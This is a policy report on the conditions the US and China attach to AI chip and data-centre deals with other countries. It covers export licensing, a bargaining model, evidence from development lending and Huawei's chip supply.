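# US and Chinese offers of AI infrastructure to other countries, and the conditions attached to them

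## The deals, the parties and the kinds of condition

AI infrastructure is the equipment used to train and run AI models: chips, servers, data centres, networks, and the cloud services that rent these out. Most countries cannot make the chips, which are the scarcest part. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the leading ones, and the main Chinese alternative is Ascend, a line from the telecommunications company Huawei. A country that wants its own large data centres therefore buys or rents from the US or China, which now compete for this business in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and North Africa.

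Deals for AI infrastructure rarely cover only price and delivery. The supplier or its government may also set requirements about who will use the machines and for what, whose equipment can be installed alongside them, or where the buyer invests. These requirements are governance conditions. A partner country is any country other than the United States or China that buys or hosts AI infrastructure from either.

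### How a deal comes together

A deal usually starts with a government, or a company close to one, that wants computing power. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a "sovereign cloud", computing for public services that stays under the country's own control. Core42 belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group involved in many of the Gulf deals.

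The cloud operator gets its chips from a chip maker, usually Nvidia if the operator is American. Someone also has to pay for land, power, buildings and servers long before customers start paying, and banks, state funds or development lenders may provide some of the money. If US export controls cover the chips and the destination, the exporter also needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those controls. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get such licences for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the Biden administration. It used them to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there.

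A buyer in one deal can be a supplier in another. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 jointly announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre (Dent and Rumley, *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, Washington Institute for Near East Policy, 2024). The companies also have to take Congress into account, though it signs none of these contracts. In July 2024, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives demanded an intelligence briefing on G42's ties to China.

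BIS defines the parties to a licence application. The applicant asks for the licence, the purchaser is the person abroad who enters into the transaction, the ultimate consignee receives the goods, and the end user "ultimately uses" them. One firm can fill several of these roles. Cloud computing makes the end user hard to identify, because an operator can keep the chips in its own building while a customer on another continent rents their computing power, and nothing crosses a border. For AI infrastructure, the useful meaning of end user is therefore the person or organisation that finally uses either the item or the computing power it provides.

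### Why Washington has a say

Nvidia designs chips but relies on foundries to make them. One of these, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, has 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced chips, by one estimate that Dent and Rumley cite. US law still applies to a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States.

The reason is the reach of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out. The regulations cover all items of US origin "wherever located", so a US-origin chip remains subject to them after sale and resale. They also cover many foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to an AI chip that meets two conditions. The first is that the chip belongs to a controlled class and is either the direct product of listed US technology or software or made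 in a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. The second is that someone knows the chip is bound for "any location worldwide", which in practice is always the case. Nearly the whole advanced chip industry uses American design software and manufacturing equipment, so few leading chips fall outside the rule.

Whether a chip is controlled depends on its performance. The main measure is total processing performance, which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The top category includes chips that score 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also includes chips that score as little as 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine smaller chips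 to get the same performance.

Whether a chip subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the use. BIS assigns countries to Country Groups, which set how strictly it treats exports to them. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and A:5 covers favoured partners. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, records that BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 but continued to require licences for AI chips sent there unless the recipients were government agencies or companies on an approved list.

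BIS also chooses how much of its rules to enforce. The regulations required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, but under guidance from May 2025 BIS enforced this only for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for those companies wherever they were located. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), summarised it as restoring the requirement for the three groups and adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned recipients. The direct product rule kept its worldwide reach, so Washington can extend enforcement to more countries without claiming new jurisdiction.

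An export licence is BIS's permission for one exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* sets out the rules. The licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. The exporter is responsible for the conditions, except those directed at another party, and must send them in writing to whoever they bind, such as the manager of a data centre in Abu Dhabi. If the licence requires it, the exporter must also get a written acknowledgment. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

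Under one provision, if an item later becomes exportable without a licence, conditions that existed only because of the licence no longer bind the exporter or the foreign recipient. Relaxing a licensing requirement can therefore release buyers from promises they have already made, unless a contract repeats them.

Most of these measures exist to stop diversion, which means passing controlled chips, or access to them, to someone not authorised to have them. This can be done by smuggling servers or by renting out computing power. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. Both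 forms of diversion are hard to detect from Washington. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on the ability to check end use after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability. Because someone has to do this checking, many of the conditions concern customer records and physical security.

### Five kinds of condition

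A security condition protects chips, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, diversion or unauthorised access. BIS does not publish individual licences, and the clearest wording comes from a rule on sales to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter who wants case-by-case review for a chip such as Nvidia's H200 must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", which are identity checks like those banks make, to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Microsoft has disclosed only that its licences for the UAE carried strong cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions.

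An exclusion condition requires the buyer to remove or refuse equipment, staff, customers or investors from a rival country. The November 2026 rule contains one that applies to customers. As Morrison Foerster explain, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. An operator that wants to avoid that licence has to turn large Chinese customers away or keep them under the threshold. The purpose is much the same as that of the identity checks, but a buyer can meet a security condition with better locks and records, while an exclusion condition requires it to give up a business relationship.

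Use conditions limit how the infrastructure may be used, for instance by barring surveillance or military work. The January 2026 rule on China requires the exporter to certify that the sale does not breach the controls on military end uses and end users. While the UAE was in Group D:4, it faced a broader restriction on goods of any kind meant for missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. BIS lifted that restriction in July 2026.

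Safety conditions address dangers from AI models themselves, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon. Clear examples are hard to find. The closest is in the partnership that Microsoft and G42 formed in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement to apply best practices for the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". Responsible deployment could include testing models for dangerous capabilities, but the phrase does not require it, and "secure" and "trusted" describe guarded chips at least as well as they describe tested models.

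Commercial conditions concern money or ownership. The July 2026 rule let G42 and Core42 receive AI chips without a licence, but they must apply again to keep doing so if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The rule on China also includes commercial conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and they must not delay American orders.

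### Who imposes them, and whom they protect

All the security, exclusion, use and commercial clauses above come from BIS, through a licence or through the rule that decides who needs one. BIS can tighten or waive them without asking the buyer. A treaty-like agreement, such as the AI framework that the United States and the UAE concluded in May 2025, binds governments politically. Company contracts bind only their signatories, though governments may be closely involved. The Microsoft–G42 promise, for example, is in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is between the two companies. They drew it up in consultation with both governments, which, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), also oversee it. A lender can write any of the five kinds of condition into a loan and withhold money until the borrower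 complies.

Officials and companies tend to call all of these conditions safeguards, but the word can refer to three different goals: keeping chips out of Chinese hands, protecting the people who live under the government that buys them, and limiting dangerous AI. Dent and Rumley, for example, recommend that Washington clarify "safety and security requirements" for chip exporters, but the purpose they give is to protect proprietary information.

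The July 2026 rule on the UAE shows how much the goals can differ. It lets government agencies there, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. When a company applies for the same treatment, BIS considers how approval would affect American security and diplomacy, as well as the company's record of following export rules and its ability to follow them, according to the Federal Register notice. An agency could meet every requirement about diversion and still use the chips to monitor the country's residents, and a data centre full of Huawei chips could operate under a strict privacy law. A statement that a government kept or dropped "safeguards" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which kind. Rivalry with China might well strengthen exclusion conditions while weakening the others.

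### The claim to be tested

In November 2024 Dent and Rumley gave an early version of an argument that is now common. China, they wrote, was poised to offer Gulf countries alternatives, "often with fewer strings attached". If Washington refused licences to buyers who did not meet its standards, some Gulf states might see an infringement of their sovereignty and consider other suppliers. Spelled out and carried one step further, the argument makes three claims:

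1. Chinese offers carry fewer governance conditions than American ones.
2. The availability of a Chinese offer strengthens partner countries when they bargain over American terms.
3. To win the business, US suppliers and officials trade safeguards for speed.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Chinese sellers might ask for little but have too few chips for a buyer to credibly threaten to switch to them. A partner country might bargain hard and win better commercial terms but no change in the security conditions. Officials might also process licenses faster by hiring more staff, without conceding anything.

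Motive is the hardest part to establish, because governments relax conditions for many reasons. In the notice easing its treatment of the UAE, BIS cited military cooperation, the UAE's own export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but did not mention a competing Chinese offer.

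## How a rival offer changes the terms: a bargaining model and the evidence from development loans

The conditions a buyer will accept from one supplier depend on what it could get elsewhere. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is the best result it can get if the talks fail. For a government negotiating with Washington over AI chips, that might be a Huawei data centre, computing power rented abroad, another try at an American deal in two years, or nothing.

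Stefanidis's *IMF lending in sovereign default* applies the same idea to government debt. In 1989 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, began lending to countries already in default. This left them better off if talks with their creditors dragged on or failed, and in Stefanidis's model it gets them more debt forgiveness.

### The strictest terms a buyer will accept

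Suppose a government values the American deal at U before counting any conditions, and values the Chinese offer at C. Each unit of strictness in the American terms costs the government k. Each month by which the American deal arrives later than the Chinese one costs it d. If it accepts terms of strictness s and waits m months, the deal is worth U − k × s − d × m. It will sign only if that is at least C, so the strictest terms it will accept are:

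(U − C − d × m) / k

If U is 100, C is 40, k is 10 and there is no delay, the ceiling is 60 / 10, or 6 units of strictness. If Huawei improves its offer so that C rises to 70, the ceiling falls to 3. If a licence review also takes four months, with d at 5, the delay subtracts 20 from the remaining 30 points and the ceiling falls to 1.

| Situation | C | Delay | Strictest acceptable terms | Terms after an even split |
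|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Chinese offer | 40 | none | 6 | 3 |
| Strong Chinese offer | 70 | none | 3 | 1.5 |
| Strong Chinese offer, slow licence | 70 | 4 months | 1 | 0.5 |

A supplier reaches the ceiling only if it has all the bargaining power, for instance because it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Otherwise the buyer can hold out for a share of the gain. The last column assumes the two sides split the gain evenly and the supplier cares only about strictness. A supplier that also wants the sale, for the revenue or the influence, will accept looser conditions.

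The supplier also has a limit. If Washington would rather lose the sale than accept terms below 2, there is no deal in the last row and the buyer goes to China. The American terms stay just as strict but no longer bind that buyer. Critics of the Biden administration's January 2025 chip rule made this argument.

With these numbers, a month's delay is as bad for the buyer as half a unit of strictness. A licensing office that cut its review from four months to none would raise the ceiling from 1 to 3 without changing any of the conditions. The office can therefore be both fast and strict, provided it does not save the time by skipping the checks.

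### What to look for in the cases

The value of C depends on whether the rival can deliver. A Chinese offer might be worth 70 if the chips arrive and nothing if they don't, with an even chance of each. A buyer that simply weighs the odds would value this offer at 35 and accept American terms as strict as 6.5. Those terms are stricter than it would accept if the rival offer were certain to be worth 40.

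American officials have to guess C, though, because they cannot observe it. If they believe the Chinese offer is worth 70 when the buyer privately values it at 35, they will ask for at most 3 when they could have obtained up to 6.5. A bluff can therefore work as well as a real alternative, and both buyers and American exporters who want looser rules have reason to overstate the Chinese offer. In each case, officials' beliefs about Chinese supply matter as well as the actual supply.

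A supplier can respond to a rival by softening its own terms. It can also lower C by cutting the rival off from parts or by warning buyers of consequences if they use the rival's equipment. A government that does this successfully can avoid making concessions even when competition is strong.

Using a single k in the formula is a simplification, because some conditions burden the buyer more than others. A country that wants to protect its own data centre from thieves may willingly accept a rule requiring guards and access logs. For that condition k is zero or negative, and a rival offer gives neither side a reason to drop it. A rule that turns away paying customers, however, loses the buyer revenue. The buyer will push hardest against the most burdensome conditions, and the supplier will give up those it cares about least. A count of conditions before and after a rival appears could easily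 miss this change in the mix.

Rivalry can also give a supplier a reason to require that buyers refuse a competitor's equipment. This exclusion condition takes business from the rival and lowers C for the next negotiation, since a country that has removed its Huawei servers cannot quickly go back to them. But it also uses up some of the strictness that the buyer will tolerate. If the ceiling is 3 and an exclusion condition is as burdensome to the buyer as 2 ordinary units, only 1 is left for other conditions. An American negotiator who insists on the removal of Chinese equipment may then have to give way on surveillance or model testing.

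### Chinese loans and World Bank conditions

Development lending provides something close to a test of how a rival offer changes the terms. The World Bank has lent to African governments for decades and keeps a record of its conditions, and since about 2000 many of the same governments have also borrowed heavily from China. The Bank requires governments to carry out some reforms, called "prior actions", before they get the money. It also set "benchmarks", which tracked progress but did not hold up payment.

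Chinese lenders seldom ask for reforms of this kind. China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch research network on China, says that Chinese development finance comes without political conditions. The loans do have commercial conditions, such as the use of Chinese contractors or repayment secured on oil. *How China Lends* points out that neither the lenders nor the borrowers normally disclose the text of their agreements, so it is hard for outsiders to say much more about the terms.

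Angola is the standard example of a borrower using an outside option. As its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank planned to finance reconstruction on condition that the government freed markets, opened its accounts and stopped pledging oil for short-term loans. China then offered a $2 billion loan over 17 years, secured on oil. Angola took the loan and refused the reform programme. But Angola had its own oil revenue and may have been able to refuse the programme anyway. A famous case is also poor evidence about the other fifty-odd countries on the continent.

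*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017) looked for the pattern in 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013. It modelled the average number of conditions per World Bank project in each country and year, with the aid China had committed to that country the year before as the main explanatory variable. The aid figures came from AidData, which compiled them largely from media reports. According to the abstract, the World Bank attached 15 per cent fewer conditions "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid".

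The model in Hernandez (2015), the discussion paper of the same title, controlled for factors such as loan size, the number of policy fields the loan covered, the borrower's debts and how often the borrower voted with the United States at the United Nations. It also accounted for fixed differences between countries and for trends common to all of them. Accounting for common trends matters because the World Bank was cutting conditions everywhere, from more than 36 per project in 1988 to fewer than 8 in 2013.

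The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The 2015 paper reports 16 per cent fewer conditions for each "log point" of Chinese aid, which means aid multiplied by about 2.7, a much larger change than one percentage point. The 16 per cent is also doubtful, because the paper gets it by applying an exponential formula to an estimated effect of about −0.15. The same table gives an effect of about 1.3 for each extra policy field that a loan covers. That is plausible as 1.3 more conditions, but the formula would make it a rise of more than 260 per cent. If the −0.15 is also a number of conditions, then 2.7 times as much Chinese aid is associated with only 0.15 fewer conditions per project.

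The finding is also somewhat fragile. When Hernandez tested Chinese aid without the other new donors and kept only the statistically significant control variables, the effect was no longer significant. Countries that received average levels of both Chinese and Kuwaiti aid showed no net reduction in conditions. The effect appeared in low-income countries but not in middle-income ones, although Hernandez had predicted that richer borrowers would gain most because they had more bargaining power.

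### What the donors thought

Swedlund (2017), in *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?*, asked the negotiators directly, surveying 49 heads of development cooperation (the officials who run an aid agency's work in a country) across 15 African countries. Asked whether the possibility of Chinese assistance or investment currently reduced their agency's bargaining power with the government, only 20 per cent said yes, 33 per cent were not sure, and 47 per cent said no. Officials in countries with much more Chinese finance were barely more likely to say yes. When officials rated how much their agencies considered China when negotiating or planning, on a scale from 0 to 10, their average answers were around 3.

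Officials may not like to admit losing influence, even anonymously, but Swedlund also studied Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda and found a good reason to take their answers seriously: Chinese and Western money mostly paid for different things. Chinese finance went to infrastructure, farming and mining, nearly always through Chinese companies. The largest share of Western aid went to social services such as health and education. Between 2000 and 2011 traditional donors gave Tanzania over 25 times what China did, and in 2011 their aid equalled over 40 per cent of its central government's spending. Tanzania could hardly use a Chinese loan for a gas pipeline to threaten the donors who paid its nurses.

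Where the two competed directly, such as on dams and roads, Swedlund found that many governments preferred China, largely because they thought it was faster. Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, wrote that a contract that took five years to settle with the World Bank took three months with the Chinese. An aid official in Tanzania recalled hearing that a traditional donor who wanted a road in 2012 had to start in 2007, while the Chinese could start in 2011. Swedlund notes that Chinese projects are often quicker because they skip certain social and environmental safeguards, and that their reputation for speed may not always be deserved. In the model's terms, these governments were complaining about d × m at least as much as about k.

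This exception matters for AI infrastructure because a data centre is a large construction project with a few possible suppliers, which makes it more like a dam than a health budget.

Swedlund also warns that Chinese finance and weaker donor influence can coincide without one causing the other, because China tends to invest in growing economies, which depend less on aid anyway. An official in Ghana said of its government that, once oil was flowing, "they could run the country without us". The same caution applies to the Gulf states, whose wealth would give them bargaining power in Washington even if Huawei did not exist.

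### Later studies

Researchers have since tested the World Bank finding on wider samples, with mixed results. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, extended the work to 132 countries and separated prior actions from benchmarks. Maroof found that more Chinese aid was associated with fewer prior actions in Africa, but found no significant link elsewhere.

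Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied the Bank's policy loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and found that Chinese aid had no significant effect on their conditions. But countries whose votes at the United Nations were furthest from the American position got about 30 per cent more conditions than those whose votes were closest to it. Clark and Dolan looked for signs that borrowers were trading votes for leniency and found none. Officials they interviewed at the Bank doubted that staff would deliberately strip conditions from a loan, but thought it plausible that staff would hurry a programme for a favoured borrower and demand fewer reforms because there was less time for them.

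That is a serious alternative to the rivalry explanation, and it also applies to chips. If BIS gives a partner country a faster process and lighter terms, it may be responding to a Chinese offer or simply favoring a friendly country. If rivalry is the cause, buyers with a credible Chinese offer should get better terms than equally friendly buyers without one.

McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* comes closest to testing that. Because World Bank staff may not believe a borrower who threatens to turn to China, McLean measured the threat's credibility by the number of Chinese aid projects a country already had and how closely it voted with China. Pakistan, with 280 projects and a voting record close to China's, could make the threat more convincingly than Argentina, which had no Chinese aid projects before 2007 and could not make it credibly.

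McLean analyzed data on 807 Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017. Countries with closer ties to China accepted fewer conditions, even after allowing for their ties to the United States. The effect on the total number of conditions was modest, but it was clearer for those that threaten a government's hold on power, such as rules on open budgets. A country whose voting was one standard deviation further from China's got about 1.1 more conditions on public administration. Projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average. Ties to China made no difference to conditions in other areas, so governments seem to have used their leverage against the conditions that most threatened them, as the model would predict.

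Countries that vote with China tend to vote against the United States, which makes the two powers' influence hard to separate. The choice of measure also matters. Nearly all these studies count conditions, which treats a promise to publish a report as equal to a new bankruptcy law. Winter et al. (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, analysed the wording of loan agreements instead and found no sign of influence by powerful member states in their models. The influence reappeared when they counted conditions.

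A rival offer can also weaken conditions after a deal is signed. McLean cites research suggesting that borrowers with a Chinese alternative are less willing to carry out the reforms they promised. Likewise, every security condition could remain in a chip contract while nobody in the data centre checks the customer records.

Western lenders have sometimes opposed a rival offer without changing their own terms. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion minerals-for-infrastructure deal with China while hoping for large-scale debt relief from the IMF, the World Bank and Western governments. The Chinese deal would have disqualified it from that relief. To satisfy the Western side, the Congolese government cut the deal to $6.2 billion, by Swedlund's figures, and dropped the use of mining assets as collateral.

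### When the outside option fails

In *Can International Organizations Constrain States?* (JOP Blog), Richard Clark reports that countries belonging to rival emergency lenders, such as the Russian-led Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, negotiated less demanding IMF programmes. Lenders could prevent this by agreeing on a common set of policies, as the IMF and the European Union did in Greece and Ireland. They cooperated most easily when their leading members were close allies, so Washington and Beijing are unlikely to reach such an agreement.

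An article in the development magazine D+C, based on 104 countries between 2001 and 2017, similarly claims that Chinese loans let borrowers negotiate for fewer IMF conditions, or none. But the Global Development Policy Center's *Bailouts From Beijing*, which summarises work by the political scientist James Sundquist, explains that China stands to lose by undercutting the IMF when the borrower cannot raise money on private markets. Chinese bailouts are therefore likely to be rare unless China has some other motive.

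A past deal with China gives a country leverage only if China is ready to make another, and borrowers who find this out late can end up worse off. Kern and Reinsberg (2021), in *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality*, studied up to 162 countries between 2000 and 2018. Among those that turned to the IMF, a one-standard-deviation increase in Chinese loans was associated with 2.58 more IMF conditions. The explanation in the published version, Kern and Reinsberg (2022), fits the same model as Hernandez's result, though the two findings seem opposed. Under that explanation, these governments had already borrowed from China, and a shock had hit the projects that were supposed to repay the loans. They had nowhere else to borrow, so their C had fallen sharply and they accepted whatever conditions the IMF set.

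Judging by the loan studies, a Chinese alternative has probably reduced some World Bank conditions, mainly in Africa, and more so where the conditions were politically painful and the alternative was believable. The studies do not show a general collapse of standards.

### From loans to chips and phone networks

Money is easier to replace than advanced AI chips, because a dollar from Beijing can pay for the same cement as a dollar from Washington. Very few companies make the chips, and a buyer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips also has to adapt its software. The Chinese offer may therefore be worth much less to the buyer than its price and specifications suggest, even if Huawei can fill the order.

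An American supplier of AI infrastructure also keeps some leverage long after the sale, whereas the World Bank's leverage weakens once it has paid out a policy loan, which it now does all at once after the borrower completes the prior actions. A data centre needs spare parts, software updates and, within a few years, newer chips, and BIS can revoke an export licence at any time. The buyer must also judge whether a Chinese supplier will still be delivering in five years, which is harder than judging whether the first shipment will arrive.

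Washington also has more at stake in its conditions than the World Bank has in most of its reforms. The Bank can drop a reform and still make the loan, and much of the harm falls on the borrower's citizens. But dropping the checks that keep chips away from China would defeat the purpose of BIS's export controls. Security conditions should therefore hold up better under competition than the Bank's reforms did. Conditions that mainly protect the buyer's own residents look more like the reforms the Bank gave up.

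Finally, most African governments never had to choose. They took Chinese money for dams and Western money for clinics, which is a large part of why Swedlund found so little effect. An exclusion condition forces a choice, which makes the Chinese offer matter in negotiations where it might otherwise have had little influence.

The American campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment is a closer precedent on this point. From 2018 US officials pressed other governments to keep Huawei out of their new mobile networks, and warned that they might share less intelligence with those that refused. No American company supplied complete networks, so the officials promoted Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung instead, and sometimes offered money. In January 2021 a US government lender agreed to lend Ecuador up to $3.5 billion, partly to refinance Chinese debt, and Ecuador agreed to keep Chinese companies out of its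 telecoms networks. Close allies were the most likely to comply. Australia barred Huawei in August 2018, and Sweden did so in 2020. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. That May, Washington moved to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's equipment, and in July the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Washington had changed Britain's decision by making Huawei's offer worse. Germany agreed a partial phase-out only in 2024, and operators in the Gulf and much of Africa and Southeast Asia kept buying from Huawei, which could supply 5G equipment cheaply and in quantity. It is not yet clear that Huawei can do the same with AI chips.

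## What Chinese suppliers offer and what they ask in return

The first of the three claims this report tests is that Chinese offers carry fewer governance conditions than American ones. The claim can only be tested for products that Chinese suppliers actually offer. Anyone can download a Chinese AI model for free, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services in many countries. But it is much harder for a foreign government to get Huawei's best AI chips, which would have to replace Nvidia's.

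### Clouds and data centres abroad

Chinese companies and state lenders have built phone networks, data centres and "smart city" systems in roughly 80 countries, Matthew Rose writes in the Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026). Rose works for Snowflake, an American data company, and wants US firms to compete harder for this business. The figure is also a poor measure of computing power, since a country counts the same whether it bought a rural phone network or a large data centre.

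*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and records each one's operator, meaning whoever runs the facility or provides cloud services from it. The operator matters because its home government can give it orders. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to answer government demands for data wherever it is stored.

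| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From elsewhere | 12% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Data centres run by American companies accounted for almost ten times as much investment as those run by Chinese companies, even though the Chinese total includes data centres inside China. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators. Elsewhere, Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

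These figures probably understate China's role. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that public information on Chinese companies is thin and that more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. They also did not count a company as an operator if it only supplied hardware or money, which is often what Huawei and Chinese banks do. The value includes planned projects, so a $1 billion announcement outweighs a much smaller data centre that is already running. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals and before Huawei began its current push abroad.

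Alibaba also announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands in September 2025. Customers rent computing power by the hour and can leave more easily than a government that has bought a data centre. But Alibaba keeps control of the machines, so renting is a weak substitute for sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure under a country's own legal and practical control.

### How good Ascend chips are, and how many there are

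Huawei's current chip for demanding work, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to specifications the company published in September 2025. Nvidia's H200, on sale since 2024, performs about 2,000 trillion, and the newer B200 about 4,500 trillion. Huawei plans to double the computing power with each generation, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On that schedule, the Ascend 960 would match the H200 in 2027, and the 970 would come close to the B200 in 2028. Huawei's individual chips would therefore remain at least three years behind Nvidia's.

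Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September 2026 that its largest systems can support up to a million processors. This works if the connections are fast enough, but it uses a lot of electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system used 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's comparable rack. That would be a problem for a country with a strained grid, though perhaps not for an oil-rich Gulf state.

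Software is another drawback for the buyer. Wang put Ascend's monthly developers at 5,270, while Nvidia counts its developers in the millions, though not on a monthly basis. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. A partner country that mainly wants to run existing models would lose less by choosing Ascend than one that hopes to train its own.

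Supply is the bigger obstacle. Huawei publishes no output figures, and outside estimates have varied widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Demand in China has grown at least as fast. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, four-fifths of Kessler's maximum for Huawei's 2025 output. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components were short. US export controls have also cut Huawei off from the latest memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

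There is no reliable figure for the share left for export. Wang said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that combine many AI chips, to more than 370 customers, but named no customers and gave no breakdown (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The total therefore does not show whether any went abroad. The foreign plans Huawei has discussed are tentative. In June 2026 the head of its Latin American cloud business confirmed that the company was studying whether to use Ascend chips there, but declined to give a date (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). The company has also explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

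### Whether the export threat is small or growing

American officials and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Those who call the threat small compare total computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much as Nvidia's that year and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and raising output faster. If that is right, Washington has little reason to relax its terms, because Huawei would have no chips to sell to most of the buyers who turned to it.

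David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that China was at most two years behind in chip design, and that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, the United States would have lost. People who share this view care more about the trend than about current sales. Some recent evidence supports them. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, and a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

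Going by McGuire's numbers, Huawei is unlikely to take much of the world market soon, but it could still supply a single small buyer. One per cent of 600,000 chips is 6,000, which is enough for a respectable government data centre in a middle-sized country. Beijing could decide to make a Chinese customer wait so that it could supply a showcase project abroad. A country that wants a few thousand chips could then credibly threaten to switch to Huawei. The same threat would be less credible from a Gulf state that wants hundreds of thousands, even though that state may be richer and better connected in Washington.

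In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export rules, which makes Huawei's offer less valuable to buyers even where the chips are available.

### Free models, training and diplomacy

Chinese AI models have spread much more easily than Chinese chips. Many are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's weights so anyone can download, run and modify it. Alibaba released more than 100 such models from one family in 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in the United States and China engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American patents rarely mention Chinese open models, perhaps because companies' lawyers are wary of disclosing their use.

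Chinese AI models that can be downloaded come with few conditions. The developer may attach a licence, but it cannot see who is running a downloaded copy or take the copy back. The models add little to a government's leverage over chips because they can run on Nvidia processors. A country can adopt DeepSeek's models, for example, and still need American hardware.

Beijing controls some exports of AI technology. Since 2020, companies have needed permission to export personalised recommendation algorithms and some speech and text software. In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with export controls. Chinese companies have nonetheless continued to publish their models. If Beijing stopped them, foreign users would keep the versions they had but get no updates. A shortage of Ascend chips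 in China already limits their export, even without a formal ban.

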